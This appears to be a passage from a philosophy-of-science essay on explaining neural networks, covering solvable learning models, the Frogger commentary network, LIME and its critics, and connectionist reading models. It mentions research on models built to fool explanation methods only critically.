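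Researchers would have to examine at least some of the other networks to know that the random starting weights made no difference. The network they studied would not explain why all hundred rely on ears, just as the lattice gas does not explain why so many fluids flow alike. An explanation of the shared reliance on ears would probably involve the photographs, the architecture and the training rule. So the representative model is useful mainly for identifying what needs to be explained.

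### Which sense of "network"?

If "the network" means the training process, all four accounts weigh against the proposal. Bokulich requires correct answers to what-if questions, and changing a finished weight by hand doesn't show how training would have gone with a different step size. For Potochnik, explanations can cite only causes of an event, and the final weights are an effect of training. Morrison values the partial independence of models, but a trained model depends entirely on its data, its architecture and the rule that trained it, and the structure it exhibits relates photographs to labels. Batterman and Rice would require a demonstration that whatever the trained model leaves out makes no difference to the training process, but it leaves out the data and the step size, which do make a difference.

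The trained model can explain slightly more about the architecture. If someone doubts that a certain arrangement of units could tell cats from dogs, a trained model that does so proves that suitable weights exist. This resembles one of Dray's how-possibly explanations. But the model does not explain why this architecture suits photographs better than another, or why gradient descent finds the suitable weights among the useless ones.

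If "the network" means the whole trained model, the model cannot explain it merely by being identical to it. On Batterman and Rice's account, a minimal model must leave details out, and the trained model leaves out none of its own. A simplified description of the network could meet Bokulich's conditions if it correctly showed how the outputs depend on the inputs, and if someone established where it can be trusted. It could also satisfy Potochnik if it made a real causal pattern clear to the people seeking the explanation. Morrison would judge it case by case, probably by how well it fits what researchers already know about networks.

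The proposal works best when the explanandum is a single output. Given the weights and the input, the output is practically certain, and learning how the network came to have those weights would not change the output's probability. The weights and the input therefore easily pass Potochnik's test of adequacy. When there is only one weight, anyone can also see the pattern from them, which is that the output is about 6 because the input was 3 and the network roughly doubles it. The output of a network with a billion weights can be derived in the same way, but the derivation shows no pattern that a loan applicant or an engineer could recognize.

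## Simple solvable models of how networks learn

A much simpler network might explain how a network learns, even if the trained weights do not. A one-weight network is easy to understand, but it approaches every right answer at the same pace, while real networks learn some things long before others. Adding a second weight is enough to produce this difference in timing.

### Two weights in a row

Take the earlier network with two weights in a row, *f*(*x*) = *abx*. Suppose its training example has an input of 1 and a right answer of *s*, so that the loss is ½(*s* − *ab*)². If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights change almost continuously, at the rates

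d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*) and d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

where *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The rate for each weight contains the other weight, so both change slowly while they are small, and as each grows it speeds up the other. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product *u* = *ab* follows

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

Biologists use an equation of the same form for a population that multiplies until its surroundings can support no more. The product rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at *s*. Starting from *u*₀, it reaches half of *s* at

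*t* = ln((*s* − *u*₀)/*u*₀) / 2*s*

Here *s* is the strength of a pattern in the data. Starting from 0.01, the network reaches half the pattern's strength at about *t* = 0.75 if *s* is 4, and at about *t* = 2.3 if *s* is 1. At *t* = 1, it has learned 88% of the stronger pattern and 7% of the weaker one.

Smaller starting weights make each step look more sudden. If *u* starts at a millionth, the two half-way points move to about 1.9 and 6.9, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes about 0.55 for the strong pattern and 2.2 for the weak one, so the network appears to learn nothing for most of its training.

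With a single weight, *u* would change at the rate *s* − *u*, and both patterns would reach half strength at time 0.7 or so. The order of learning therefore depends on the second weight, even though *wx* can express every function that *abx* can.

### Canaries, salmon, oaks and roses

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for linear networks, whose units add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total unchanged. Such a network may have thousands of weights, so they simplified it with singular value decomposition, which splits the correlations between inputs and right answers into separate patterns, each with its own strength *s*. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights keep the patterns separate, each pattern grows as *u* does in the two-weight network. Small random starting weights give nearly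 the same curves.

The patterns a network learns can match familiar categories. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) describes a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One pattern separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. The network learns the animal–plant pattern before the weaker ones because it accounts for more of the data.

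Learning in this order produces a temporary mistake. Of the four things, only the canary can fly, so a network that has learned only what they have in common gives each a score of a quarter for flying. Once it has separated animals from plants, it raises the score to a half for both the canary and the salmon. The salmon's score falls to zero only when the network separates birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones, which no experience could have taught them directly. A linear network without a hidden layer never makes this kind of mistake while learning.

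The linear solutions answer what-if questions well, but only for a very restricted kind of network. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, describes the "gold standard" as an exact solution for networks of any depth and data of any structure, and the linear solutions are far from that.

### Do larger networks learn this way?

Saxe and colleagues made the first comparison themselves in 2013, when they trained a small nonlinear network on 32 inputs, each with 1,000 properties generated from a branching tree. The network learned the patterns in roughly the predicted order and at roughly the predicted times, with some delay. They warned that the agreement was "likely to be problem dependent" and that their solutions should stop being accurate once a network becomes strongly nonlinear. A nonlinear network in an earlier study had also separated animals from plants before it separated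 birds from fish.

Other researchers have found signs that image networks also learn simple things first. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kalimeris and colleagues found that a network's early progress could be attributed to learning a linear classifier, and that it learned more complex functions later. However, this finding doesn't test the equation for *u*.

A closer test comes from networks that learn from unlabelled photographs. Engineers train them to give similar outputs for two crops of the same picture while keeping the outputs for different pictures varied. In *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) solved a linear version of this training exactly. In their solution, the network's outputs begin almost identical for every picture and then gain one dimension at a time, with a drop in the loss each time.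 The researchers then trained deep image networks with three loss functions and saw the same stepwise pattern with each. The steps were clearest when the starting weights were small, but they also appeared with ordinary settings. The match was only qualitative, although the theory also predicts when each step occurs.

In this linear model, the steps come from the loss function rather than from having several layers, so they appear even with a single layer of weights. Either cause can produce the same staircase, so seeing one in a large network does not establish which cause is responsible. Removing the hidden layers would distinguish the two, at least for linear networks, but making the starting weights smaller would not, because it sharpens the steps in both models.

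Evidence from language models is more indirect. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) tracked four models during training, the largest with about two billion parameters, and found that the strengths of the patterns in their weight matrices stabilized at about the same time as the loss on held-out text. This regularity is worth explaining, but it doesn't show that the models learned the strongest patterns in the text first.

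### Very wide networks

Another way to make training solvable is to assume that layers have infinitely many units. This idealization resembles the crow model's infinite population, but its effect depends on an easily overlooked choice.

A larger network can combine 10,000 copies of the two-weight network side by side, with every weight starting at either 1 or −1. It adds up the 10,000 products and scales the total down to keep it from becoming enormous. If it divides the total by 100, the square root of the number of copies, each weight needs to move by only 0.005 to raise the output for an input of 1 by one unit. If it divides by 10,000, each weight has to move by 0.5. As the number of copies grows, the required movement shrinks towards zero when the network divides by the square root of that number, but stays at 0.5 when it divides by the number itself.

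Theorists call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. In the lazy limit the weights move so little that a straight-line approximation around their starting values describes the whole of training:

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ stands for all the weights, θ₀ for their starting values, and ∇*f* for how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. With a squared loss, training becomes a standard statistics problem that theorists can solve, and they can calculate how well the resulting network will do on new examples.

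In lazy training, however, the activations of the hidden units also hardly change. If no unit responds to the shape of an animal's ears at the start, none will learn to. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, says that a theorem about lazy training may explain why very wide networks reach a good solution but not how they learn features. The lazy-training approximation also tends to overestimate how many examples a network needs.

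The rich limit, in which features can develop, has led to a method for choosing the step size for very large networks. Trying many step sizes on such a network takes too much compute, and with the usual settings the best step size gets smaller as networks get wider. Theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and step sizes with width so that training stays in the rich regime. When researchers trained language models of several widths this way, the best step size was nearly the same for all of them. Engineers can therefore find it on a small model and use it for a large one.

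### A mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026) argues that results like these are the beginnings of a theory, which it calls learning mechanics. It points to five bodies of work. The first two are solvable models and limits such as infinite width. The third consists of simple laws found by experiment, such as scaling laws, which describe how a network's loss falls steadily as engineers add data, computing power or weights. The fourth explains how settings such as the step size affect training. The fifth concerns behaviour that very different networks share, which might have a simple common explanation.

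One of the laws is a good example of a quantitative success. It concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning how strongly the loss curves in the direction in which it curves most. If a loss is ½*hw*², its sharpness is *h*, and each step of gradient descent multiplies *w* by 1 − η*h*, where η is the step size. When *h* is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots and lands farther from the bottom than it began. (The one-weight network had a sharpness of 1, so a step size of 3 was bound to fail.)

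When Jeremy Cohen and others trained three architectures on a standard set of small photographs, the sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η, this limit, and then stayed at or just above it. This happened across a range of step sizes. With a step size of 0.02, for example, the sharpness should settle near 100, and with 0.01 near 200.

The two-weight network helps show why step size matters. If *s* is 4, the weights 2 and 2 give the right answer, and so do 1 and 4. The sharpness of the loss at these points is *a*² + *b*², which is 8 for the first pair and 17 for the second. Training with very small steps never changes *a*² − *b*², so the starting weights determine which pair the network reaches. But with a step size of 0.2, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is below 10, which allows the first pair but not the second.

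In larger networks, Alex Damian and others showed that overshooting back and forth pushes the weights towards places where the loss curves less, which keeps the sharpness near the limit. It is less clear why the sharpness rises. Theorists have proved that it does in linear networks, but they can't yet explain it quantitatively in realistic ones. The law also describes training that uses all the examples at every step, whereas engineers usually use a small batch at a time.

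### Are the missing details irrelevant?

Batterman and Rice would not accept resemblance alone as an explanation, and some of the details that simple networks leave out matter. Taking away the second weight removes the order of learning, and how a wide network's output is scaled determines whether it learns features.

How a network learns also depends on the loss function. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies Saxe and colleagues' solution to a simplified language model. The model learns patterns one after another with a squared loss, but all at the same time with a suitably weighted version of that loss. This is a significant concern because the exact solution needs a squared loss, while language models normally use a different one, and changing the loss can change the behaviour the simplified model is meant to explain.

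Within the simple model, Saxe and colleagues did give one demonstration of the right kind. Suppose a category consists of *K*ₒ items that tend to share *K*𝒻 properties, hidden among *N*ₒ items and *N*𝒻 properties in all. Whether a linear network can find the category depends on these four numbers, and on how common the properties are inside and outside it, only through a single quantity:

*C* = SNR × *K*ₒ*K*𝒻 / √(*N*ₒ*N*𝒻)

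SNR measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. The network does not learn a category if *C* is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, the network can learn a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties, which has a *C* of about 1.26, but cannot learn one of 30 items sharing 30 properties, which has a *C* of 0.71. A category of 20 items sharing 80 properties has the same *C* as one of 40 sharing 40. Renormalization similarly shows which details are irrelevant in magnets, but this result covers only linear networks.

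For wide networks, every way of scaling the network with its width that keeps training stable and allows learning leads to either the lazy or the rich limit. But this result describes what happens as width grows toward infinity, and the widths of real networks are much smaller than the sizes of their training sets. The result does not fully explain why the best step size already stops changing at the widths engineers use.

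Many theorists assume that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as a computer's grid of points approximates a continuous fluid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They admit that nobody has made it precise or proved it, but they think little of the mathematical work on large models makes sense without it. They say a general benefit of finite size that networks could get in no other way would refute it.

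Most of the evidence for universality is also observational. For example, image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Networks trained on different tasks also develop similar activations, but how similar they seem depends on the measure. Simon and colleagues list the extent of this similarity as an open question.

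A simple model can sometimes show that a detail is unnecessary for a phenomenon by reproducing the phenomenon without it. As a network grows, its error on new examples may fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent that many people thought peculiar to deep learning. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduced it with a simple linear model, so double descent requires neither depth nor learned features. Deep networks could still show it for a different reason, but anyone who thinks they do now has to explain why. Wilson still regards feature learning as one of the things that set deep networks apart.

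### From small models to the largest systems

Critics doubt that much of this work applies to the systems people use. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, calls the problem a "transfer gap" and includes the exact solutions for linear networks among his examples of idealized theory. He says such theorems rarely lead to predictions that could be observed in a real model, so experiments cannot prove them wrong. Timothy Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that theory's predictive reach is often "narrowly circumscribed", and contrasts it with gravity, which is the same for the Moon as for a falling stone. He considers the main exceptions to be the scaling laws and the predictions from infinite width about how to set the step size.

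Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of an entire large language model would take a long time, but reply that theories of its parts are already useful, as the method for choosing step sizes shows. This is a fair answer to the charge that the work has no practical value, though it is less convincing as an answer about explanation, because a theory of step sizes does not show whether large networks learn strong patterns first, or why. Even the scaling laws still need explaining. Theorists have many proposals for why the loss falls as it does, but they cannot yet use the data and the architecture alone to calculate how fast it will fall.

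Diaz-Rodriguez proposes a better approach, in which theorists state what pattern their idea predicts in a realistic network and under what conditions the pattern should disappear, then look for both. One of his examples is the lazy approximation. If it holds for real image networks, their outputs early in training should match those of the straight-line version, and the match should improve with width and fade as features develop. Researchers who ran both versions side by side found the early match.

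The same could be done for the order of learning. If a large network learns strong patterns first for the same reason the two-weight network does, then weighting the loss so that weak patterns count for more should make the network learn them earlier. Researchers would also need to measure the patterns' strengths from the data before training. Otherwise they might call whatever the network learned first the strongest pattern, which would be circular.

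### What one trained network computes

These models explain the learning network better than its final weights do. Researchers can use them to work out how training would have gone with a different step size or loss, or with smaller starting weights, and can check the results by making those changes in experiments. Where the models have passed such tests, they explain regularities of training, such as why progress comes in steps or why the sharpness stops rising. Bokulich's justificatory step is still missing for most large networks, so for those networks the models mainly show how training could produce these regularities.

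Simple solvable models do not explain what a particular trained network computes. Even Saxe and colleagues' exact solution determines the network's outputs and how similar its hidden activations are for a canary and a salmon, but not what each hidden unit does, because that depends on the random starting weights. For a network trained on photographs, theorists would also have to know what the patterns in the data are, and nobody has a list of such patterns comparable to distinctions like "animal or plant".

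Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics will be "too low-level" to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare it to physics, and compare the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology. A theory of training might one day explain why a bank's network learned to use postcodes before income, without showing whether the network used the postcode when it refused a particular customer.

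## A Frogger commentator and a linear approximation

To find out why a bank's network refused a particular customer, engineers often build a second, explaining model after the network is finished. Grimsley discusses a case in which the explaining model was another neural network, and thinks it made matters worse. LIME, a widely used method, instead uses an equation short enough to work out by hand.

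### A network that comments on a game

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a neural network to comment in English on the moves of a program playing the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river. They wanted the comments to give the sort of reasons a person would give, not to report how the program had chosen its moves. They pointed out that people often make up plausible reasons on the spot because they have no conscious access to the real ones.

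Twelve people on three continents recorded themselves playing the game and thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to particular moves. From the resulting 225 pairs, the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules for producing suitable sentences in any situation in the game. The choice of rule depends on the layout of the board before the move, the move itself and the layout afterwards. The network received the same three things and learned to produce the kind of sentence that the grammar would. (Grimsley describes researchers who paused the game to ask people for their reasons, but that was a later study.)

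The researchers then tested the network on examples left out of its training. They counted a comment as accurate if the sentence it most resembled came from the right rule of the grammar. The network's comments were accurate 78% of the time on a map with few obstacles, 69% on a fuller one and 80% on a crowded one. Always using the most common rule would have been accurate 17% to 20% of the time.

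In a second experiment, 53 adults imagined that they were confined to a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves. One gave the network's comments, one only announced each move, and one displayed the numerical values of its options. Participants were most satisfied with the commenting robot, which one of them said "felt like a friend rather than a robot," and least satisfied with the robot that displayed numbers.

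Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a similar network on players' spoken explanations. The game stopped for ten seconds after every move while the player explained it aloud, and software transcribed the explanation. They made two versions of the network. The first received only the squares near the frog, and the second received the whole board. When the frog moved right, the first version generated the reason that there were cars to the left and in front, and the second generated the reason that a more central position left more time to react. The move was the same, so the difference between the reasons came entirely from the commentator.

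*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), which looks back on the project, describes its first phase as an "existence proof" that programs could generate such comments. The first phase did show this, but whether the comments explain anything about the program is a separate question.

### Does a second black box explain anything?

Grimsley's first complaint is that the comments are not true reports of how the program chose its moves, which the researchers had already said. His second, which he considers much deeper, is that the commenting network is as opaque as the system it is supposed to explain. Anyone who relies on it has therefore explained nothing and now has two systems to explain, and adding a third network to explain the second would make it three.

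Philosophers call a regress vicious if its first step cannot work until every later step has worked. Whether this one is vicious depends on what the second network is supposed to lack.

Something can explain without having been explained itself, as Fisher's account of the sex ratio showed. If everything had to be explained before it could explain anything else, the regress would be vicious. An explanation may even introduce something new to explain. In 1846 astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by the pull of Neptune, a planet nobody had previously identified. They then had a new planet to account for, but they had still explained the irregularities. Grimsley is right that a second network adds something else unexplained, but many good explanations do too.

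A more reasonable demand is that the person asking must understand the explanans. In *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) imagines that Alice asks why a network labelled a picture as a cat, and Bob answers by writing out the network's complete formula. The formula is perfectly accurate but doesn't help Alice. The same is true of a trained model offered as an explanation of itself, and a second network of the same size would help her no more.

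This demand is met as soon as Alice reaches something she understands, so it does not lead to an endless regress. In the Frogger case she reaches it at once, because the explanans is the comment about the cars, which any English speaker can follow. The network that produced the comment is not part of the explanans, just as a doctor's brain is not part of her explanation of a rash.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that even Bob's formula explains the label, since it meets Hempel's requirements. They think complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For instance, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input, someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace the network with the rule that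 the output equals the input.

Erasmus and colleagues admit that their definition lets in many bad explanations. It is useful here, though, because an interpretation must stand in some definite relation to the explanation it replaces. The rule for positive numbers is what remains of the network's function when we ignore the negative ones. The Frogger comments do not stand in any such relation to an explanation of the program's moves. That explanation would include the values by which the program ranks its options, and the commenting network never receives them. (Researchers have since trained networks to describe another network's activations in words, which at least gives the describing network access to what it describes.)

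Watson answers the regress objection with his "explanation game". Bob runs the opaque network on many inputs and fits a simpler model to the results. Alice asks what-if questions about Bob's model until she can predict its answers herself. The score depends on how closely Bob's model matches the network, how closely Alice's predictions match Bob's model, and how much she gains by using the result to make decisions. A critic could say that Alice and Bob together form a new algorithm, which another Alice might ask another Bob to explain, and so on forever. Watson replies that each game ends properly for its own Alice. Others can start new games, but errors will build up, as in a game of telephone.

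This answers the demand for understanding well, since an explanation only has to make sense to the person who asked for it. Watson also compares Bob's model with the original network, which helps address doubts about whether the explanation is correct. Alice's satisfaction alone wouldn't resolve those doubts, because the people who watched the Frogger robots were satisfied too.

### Trusting an instrument

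Alice may also want a reason to trust what the explaining network tells her. Researchers can give her one by testing the network on cases where they already know the answer, even if nobody can explain how it works. Sailors steered by compasses for centuries before anyone understood magnetism, because they could check the needle against the Pole Star. Trust therefore doesn't require a second network to explain the first, which would start a vicious regress because the second would need a third, and so on.

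The right test for the Frogger network would use programs whose reasons for moving are known. One program might move right whenever a car is directly ahead, and another might move right on every third turn regardless of traffic. If the commenting network could reveal why a program moved, its comments would distinguish the two. But when both programs make the same move on the same board, the network receives the same input, so its comments cannot distinguish them.

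The accuracy figures of 69% to 80% measure agreement with the grammar, so they suggest only that the network is a fairly good way to find out what people would say about a move. The network can't be used to find out why the program made that move.

So Grimsley is right to reject the comments as explanations, but not because the second network is opaque. If the researchers had generated the comments directly from their grammar, whose rules anyone can read, there would have been no second black box, but the comments would have been just as uninformative about the program. The player need not be a black box either. Ehsan and colleagues report in the 2019 study that a program using tabular Q-learning, which stores an expected score for each move in a table, learned to play effectively. That table would be a better place than the comments to start looking for why the program chose its moves.

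### A flat surface near one point

Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"). It is local because it explains one output at a time, and model-agnostic because it needs only the original model's inputs and outputs. To explain why a network refused a loan, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, such as one with a higher income and another with a smaller debt. It runs the network on each copy and fits a simple equation to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The size of each coefficient indicates how much that feature mattered. For a photograph, LIME greys out different patches and looks for those that affect the label.

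A small example shows what the equation can and cannot do. Suppose a network has learned to multiply two numbers:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁*x*₂

Someone wants to know why it gives 3 when *x*₁ is 3 and *x*₂ is 1. If LIME tries many inputs spread evenly around this point, the fitted equation will be close to

3 + (*x*₁ − 3) + 3(*x*₂ − 1)

In this neighbourhood, a small increase in *x*₁ raises the output by about the same amount, and a small increase in *x*₂ raises it by about three times that increase. At (3.1, 1.1) the equation gives 3.4 and the network gives 3.41. At (6, 3) the equation gives 12 and the network gives 18. The gap is (*x*₁ − 3)(*x*₂ − 1), so it is small near the starting point and grows quickly as both inputs move away from it.

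Every version of the regress stops here, because a person who can add and multiply needs no further model to understand the equation. The problem is now fidelity, or how closely the explaining model's outputs match the original's. The equation leaves out the multiplication of the two inputs. When *x*₁ is 6, raising *x*₂ by one adds 6 to the original's output, but the equation implies an increase of 3.

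Even so, LIME casts doubt on one of Grimsley's reasons for rejecting causal explanations of networks. He argues that nobody can establish what depends on what inside a deep network, because its units are too entangled for anyone to change one without changing the others. His main evidence concerns attention layers, which some networks use to give each word of the input a weight. In one experiment, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace altered these weights in a network that judged whether film reviews were favourable. They gave a high weight to an unimportant word like "was" instead of a word like "waste", yet the network gave the review the same score.

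This is a good reason to distrust attention weights as a guide to what the score depends on. But there are other ways to find out. Someone could delete "waste" from the review and see whether the score changes. LIME does much the same thing many times. It changes only the inputs, so the entanglement of the units does not matter, and we can use the results to answer what-if questions of the kind Woodward requires.

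### How local is local?

The answers still depend on which altered inputs LIME samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) says users should not overlook the uncertainty this sampling introduces. In the multiplication example, suppose LIME sampled only the four points (3, 1), (4, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2) and weighted them equally. The coefficients would be 1.5 and 3.5 instead of 1 and 3, because all the new points lie on one side of the original.

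The size of the neighbourhood can matter even more. Take the function *x*³ − *x* at the point where *x* is 0. A line fitted through the values at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 slopes downwards at about −1, but a line fitted through the values at −2, 0 and 2 slopes upwards at 3. If *x* were a customer's income and the function her credit score, the first line would suggest that earning more lowers her score and the second that it raises it. Neither line is simply wrong, but a customer who receives one of them without its range cannot tell which changes in income it covers.

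A more flexible explaining model would reduce the error but be harder to understand. Erasmus and colleagues discuss decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions. A tree can match a network arbitrarily closely, but trees that match useful networks tend to be very large, so Bonini's paradox arises again.

Still, researchers can test LIME on networks with known faults. Ribeiro and Singh describe a network that labelled a husky as a wolf. The researchers had deliberately chosen training photographs with snow behind every wolf and behind no husky, so a network could tell the animals apart by the background. LIME picked out the snow in the picture of the husky, and the researchers had good grounds for accepting this explanation because they had planted the fault themselves. The Frogger comments could not pass this sort of test. However, LIME's success with snow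 does not guarantee that it will find subtler faults. It also does not settle whether the features a network uses are good evidence about the world, a separate gap that Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

### The rationalization objection

Some critics think that all explaining models of this kind are misleading. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that their explanations "must be wrong". A simple model that matched a network in every case would make the network unnecessary, and one that doesn't gives a false account of the network at least some of the time. Rudin therefore recommends starting with models that people can read, at least for high-stakes decisions. Boris Babic and his co-authors similarly call explaining models "fool's gold", because they provide a plausible rationale that may have nothing to do with how the network actually reached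 its output.

There is evidence that the disagreement can be large. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Dylan Slack and others designed models to make LIME give misleading explanations. The altered applications that LIME generates often look unlike real ones, so a dishonest lender could apply one rule to real applications and a harmless one to any that look artificial, and LIME would then describe the harmless rule.

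The philosopher Will Fleisher replied to the general objection in 2022. He accepts that an equation like LIME's works quite differently from a network and sometimes disagrees with it, but denies that this prevents people from gaining real understanding. The ideal gas law has both of these faults:

*PV* = *nRT*

The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* moles of gas, where *R* is a constant. The usual derivation assumes that the molecules take up no room and do not attract each other. Real molecules do take up room and attract each other, and at high pressure the law gives noticeably wrong answers. Yet few people would say that a student who learns the law understands nothing about gases.

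Fleisher argues that LIME's equations are idealizations in the same sense. They are simple enough to understand, and they give a coefficient of zero to features that make no important difference, much as the gas law ignores forces between molecules. They also bring out a particular causal pattern, which is what Potochnik thinks idealizations are for. For a loan applicant, the useful pattern is how modest changes in her income or debts would affect the decision, so the equation can leave out what would happen if she inherited a fortune.

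He is right that falsehood alone does not disqualify an explaining model. If it did, Rudin's argument would count against much of physics. But a zero coefficient is less reassuring in LIME than in the gas law. At the point (0, 5), LIME's equation for the multiplying network is close to 5*x*₁, which gives *x*₂ no effect. That is correct as long as *x*₁ stays at zero, but if *x*₁ were 2, raising *x*₂ by one would add 2 to the output. Someone who took the zero to mean that the network ignores *x*₂ would be mistaken. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, whereas LIME's users generally have to find out where its equation fails for each network and each input.

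Fleisher argues only that nothing in principle prevents explaining models from giving understanding. He concedes that many current ones may not be well supported. For example, different methods often disagree about which features mattered most. He also accepts that if a bank tells an applicant her income was too low, it must be telling the truth about what drove the decision.

### When does an idealization deceive?

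Sullivan objects that Fleisher describes what explaining models aim at without checking whether they achieve it. She gives the cautionary example of a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the national health institute treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This simplification was deliberate, like those in the gas law, but it put too much of the blame on farmers, and the institute later removed it. Sullivan wants norms that would distinguish misleading simplifications like this one from those in the gas law.

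Sullivan begins with the purpose of the explanation. Watson's example of an unjust bank shows why purpose matters. The bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy. It refuses a poor black woman and tells her that her finances were the reason. This explanation is simple, and it is accurate because she would have got the loan if she had been wealthy. But she would also have got it if she had been white, and she might want to know this before deciding whether to sue. On Sullivan's approach, advice about how to get a loan next time can legitimately leave out race, because the applicant cannot change hers. Presenting the same advice as an account of why the bank refused her is deceptive.

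If the purpose is to understand the decision, Sullivan suggests starting from Strevens's view that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference. She draws possible tests from this view. A strict one requires the explaining model to give the same output as the network for every input. LIME clearly fails this test, and so does the equation for the multiplying network, whose output differs from the network's at (6, 3). Another test removes all the features that the explaining model treats as irrelevant and checks whether the network still reaches the same decision. A weaker kind of test requires only that the explaining model and the network agree with a certain probability.

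The strict test seems too strict for a method meant to be local. The gas law would fail a similar test, since it does not hold at every pressure. The removal test is more promising, and it can catch errors that are easy to miss. Suppose a white, wealthy customer asks the unjust bank why it accepted her. Changing only her race or only her wealth would make no difference, because the other would still get her accepted. If LIME gives very little weight to copies of the application that change both, it will assign each a coefficient close to zero, and she might conclude that neither mattered. But the bank refuses her if we remove both, so the explanation fails the test.

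However, passing the removal test is not enough. At (0, 5) the multiplying network gives zero with or without *x*₂, so LIME's equation passes, although it is useless for predicting what *x*₂ would do elsewhere. Sullivan suggests that a successful idealization may have to satisfy both the removal test and the test of matching outputs. A sensible compromise would be to require matching outputs only within a stated range, check them on inputs that LIME did not use for fitting, and tell the person who receives the explanation what the range is. This would make LIME more like the closed-orbit model of hydrogen, whose approximation also had a stated range.

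Sullivan wrote in 2024 that she knew of no experiment that had applied the removal test to these methods. She concluded that they run a considerable risk of distorting features that do make a difference. One remedy she considers is using several explaining models together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. In Slack's experiments, attacks designed to fool LIME did not work against SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among its features using a formula from game theory. However, attacks designed for SHAP also affected LIME. Using several models would also require a rule for combining those that disagree, and Sullivan acknowledges that conflicting explanations may simply confuse a customer. The remedy is probably better suited to engineers looking for faults.

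### Why the Frogger comments still fail

Fleisher's defence of LIME does not extend to the Frogger comments, although they are simpler than any equation and people like them more. An idealized model distorts some features of its target to make others clearer, so it must contain some correct information about the target. LIME gets this information by running the network repeatedly. If engineers changed how the network treats income, LIME's coefficients would change too. In the 2017 study, the researchers generated training examples for every possible move in every position, including moves a competent program would never make. They could have replaced the program with a completely different one without changing what the commentator network learned.

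A comment that mentions cars but not logs is also no evidence that the logs made no difference to the program. The comment may leave them out only because a person would not have mentioned them. A network that receives the whole board can even mention something outside the program's view, which could not have been the program's reason.

Zerilli sets a standard in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that seems easier for the comments to meet. He argues that an explanation can often be good enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified, even if it is unfaithful to the system's inner workings. It should describe the system in terms of something like beliefs and desires, and let people track what the system does. He borrows the idea from Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to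 win.

The Frogger comments have the right form, since they describe the frog as wanting to reach the next log or avoid a truck. But they do not track the program's behaviour as Dennett's description tracks a chess computer's. Someone who assumes that the chess computer wants to win can predict its next move, and the prediction may be wrong. The commenting network receives the move before it produces a reason, so it doesn't predict anything, and it would produce a reason for a blunder as easily as for a good move.

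Some of the comments may still be true. A program that plays Frogger well has presumably learned to avoid cars, and it may have moved right because there was a car ahead. To find out, someone would have to remove the car, leave the rest of the board unchanged, and see whether the program still moved right. That experiment could confirm the comment, but it would answer the question even if there were no comment.

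## Opaque networks as models of reading, skin cancer and the weather

The Frogger comments failed because nothing connected them to the program, not because the network that produced them was opaque. So an opaque model might explain something if the two are connected in the right way. Scientists have long used networks to model things outside the computer, such as how people read, and philosophers and psychologists have argued about whether such networks explain anything.

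### A network that reads aloud

English spelling is only partly regular. *Gave*, *save* and *cave* rhyme but *have* does not, and *pint* does not rhyme with *mint*. Still, skilled readers can pronounce an invented word such as *mave*. Many psychologists thought reading aloud required two mechanisms: a set of pronunciation rules for regular and invented words, and a mental dictionary for the exceptions. The effects of brain injuries seemed to support this view, because some patients can read real words but not invented ones, while others can read invented words but pronounce *sew* as "sue".

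*A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming* (Seidenberg and McClelland, 1989) described a single network with no rules or dictionary. It had 400 units for spelling, 200 hidden units and 460 units for sound, and about 170,000 weights connected spelling to sound through the hidden units. The program divided each word into overlapping groups of three letters, such as MAK and AKE for *make*, and each spelling unit responded to any of 1,000 possible groups rather than to a single letter.

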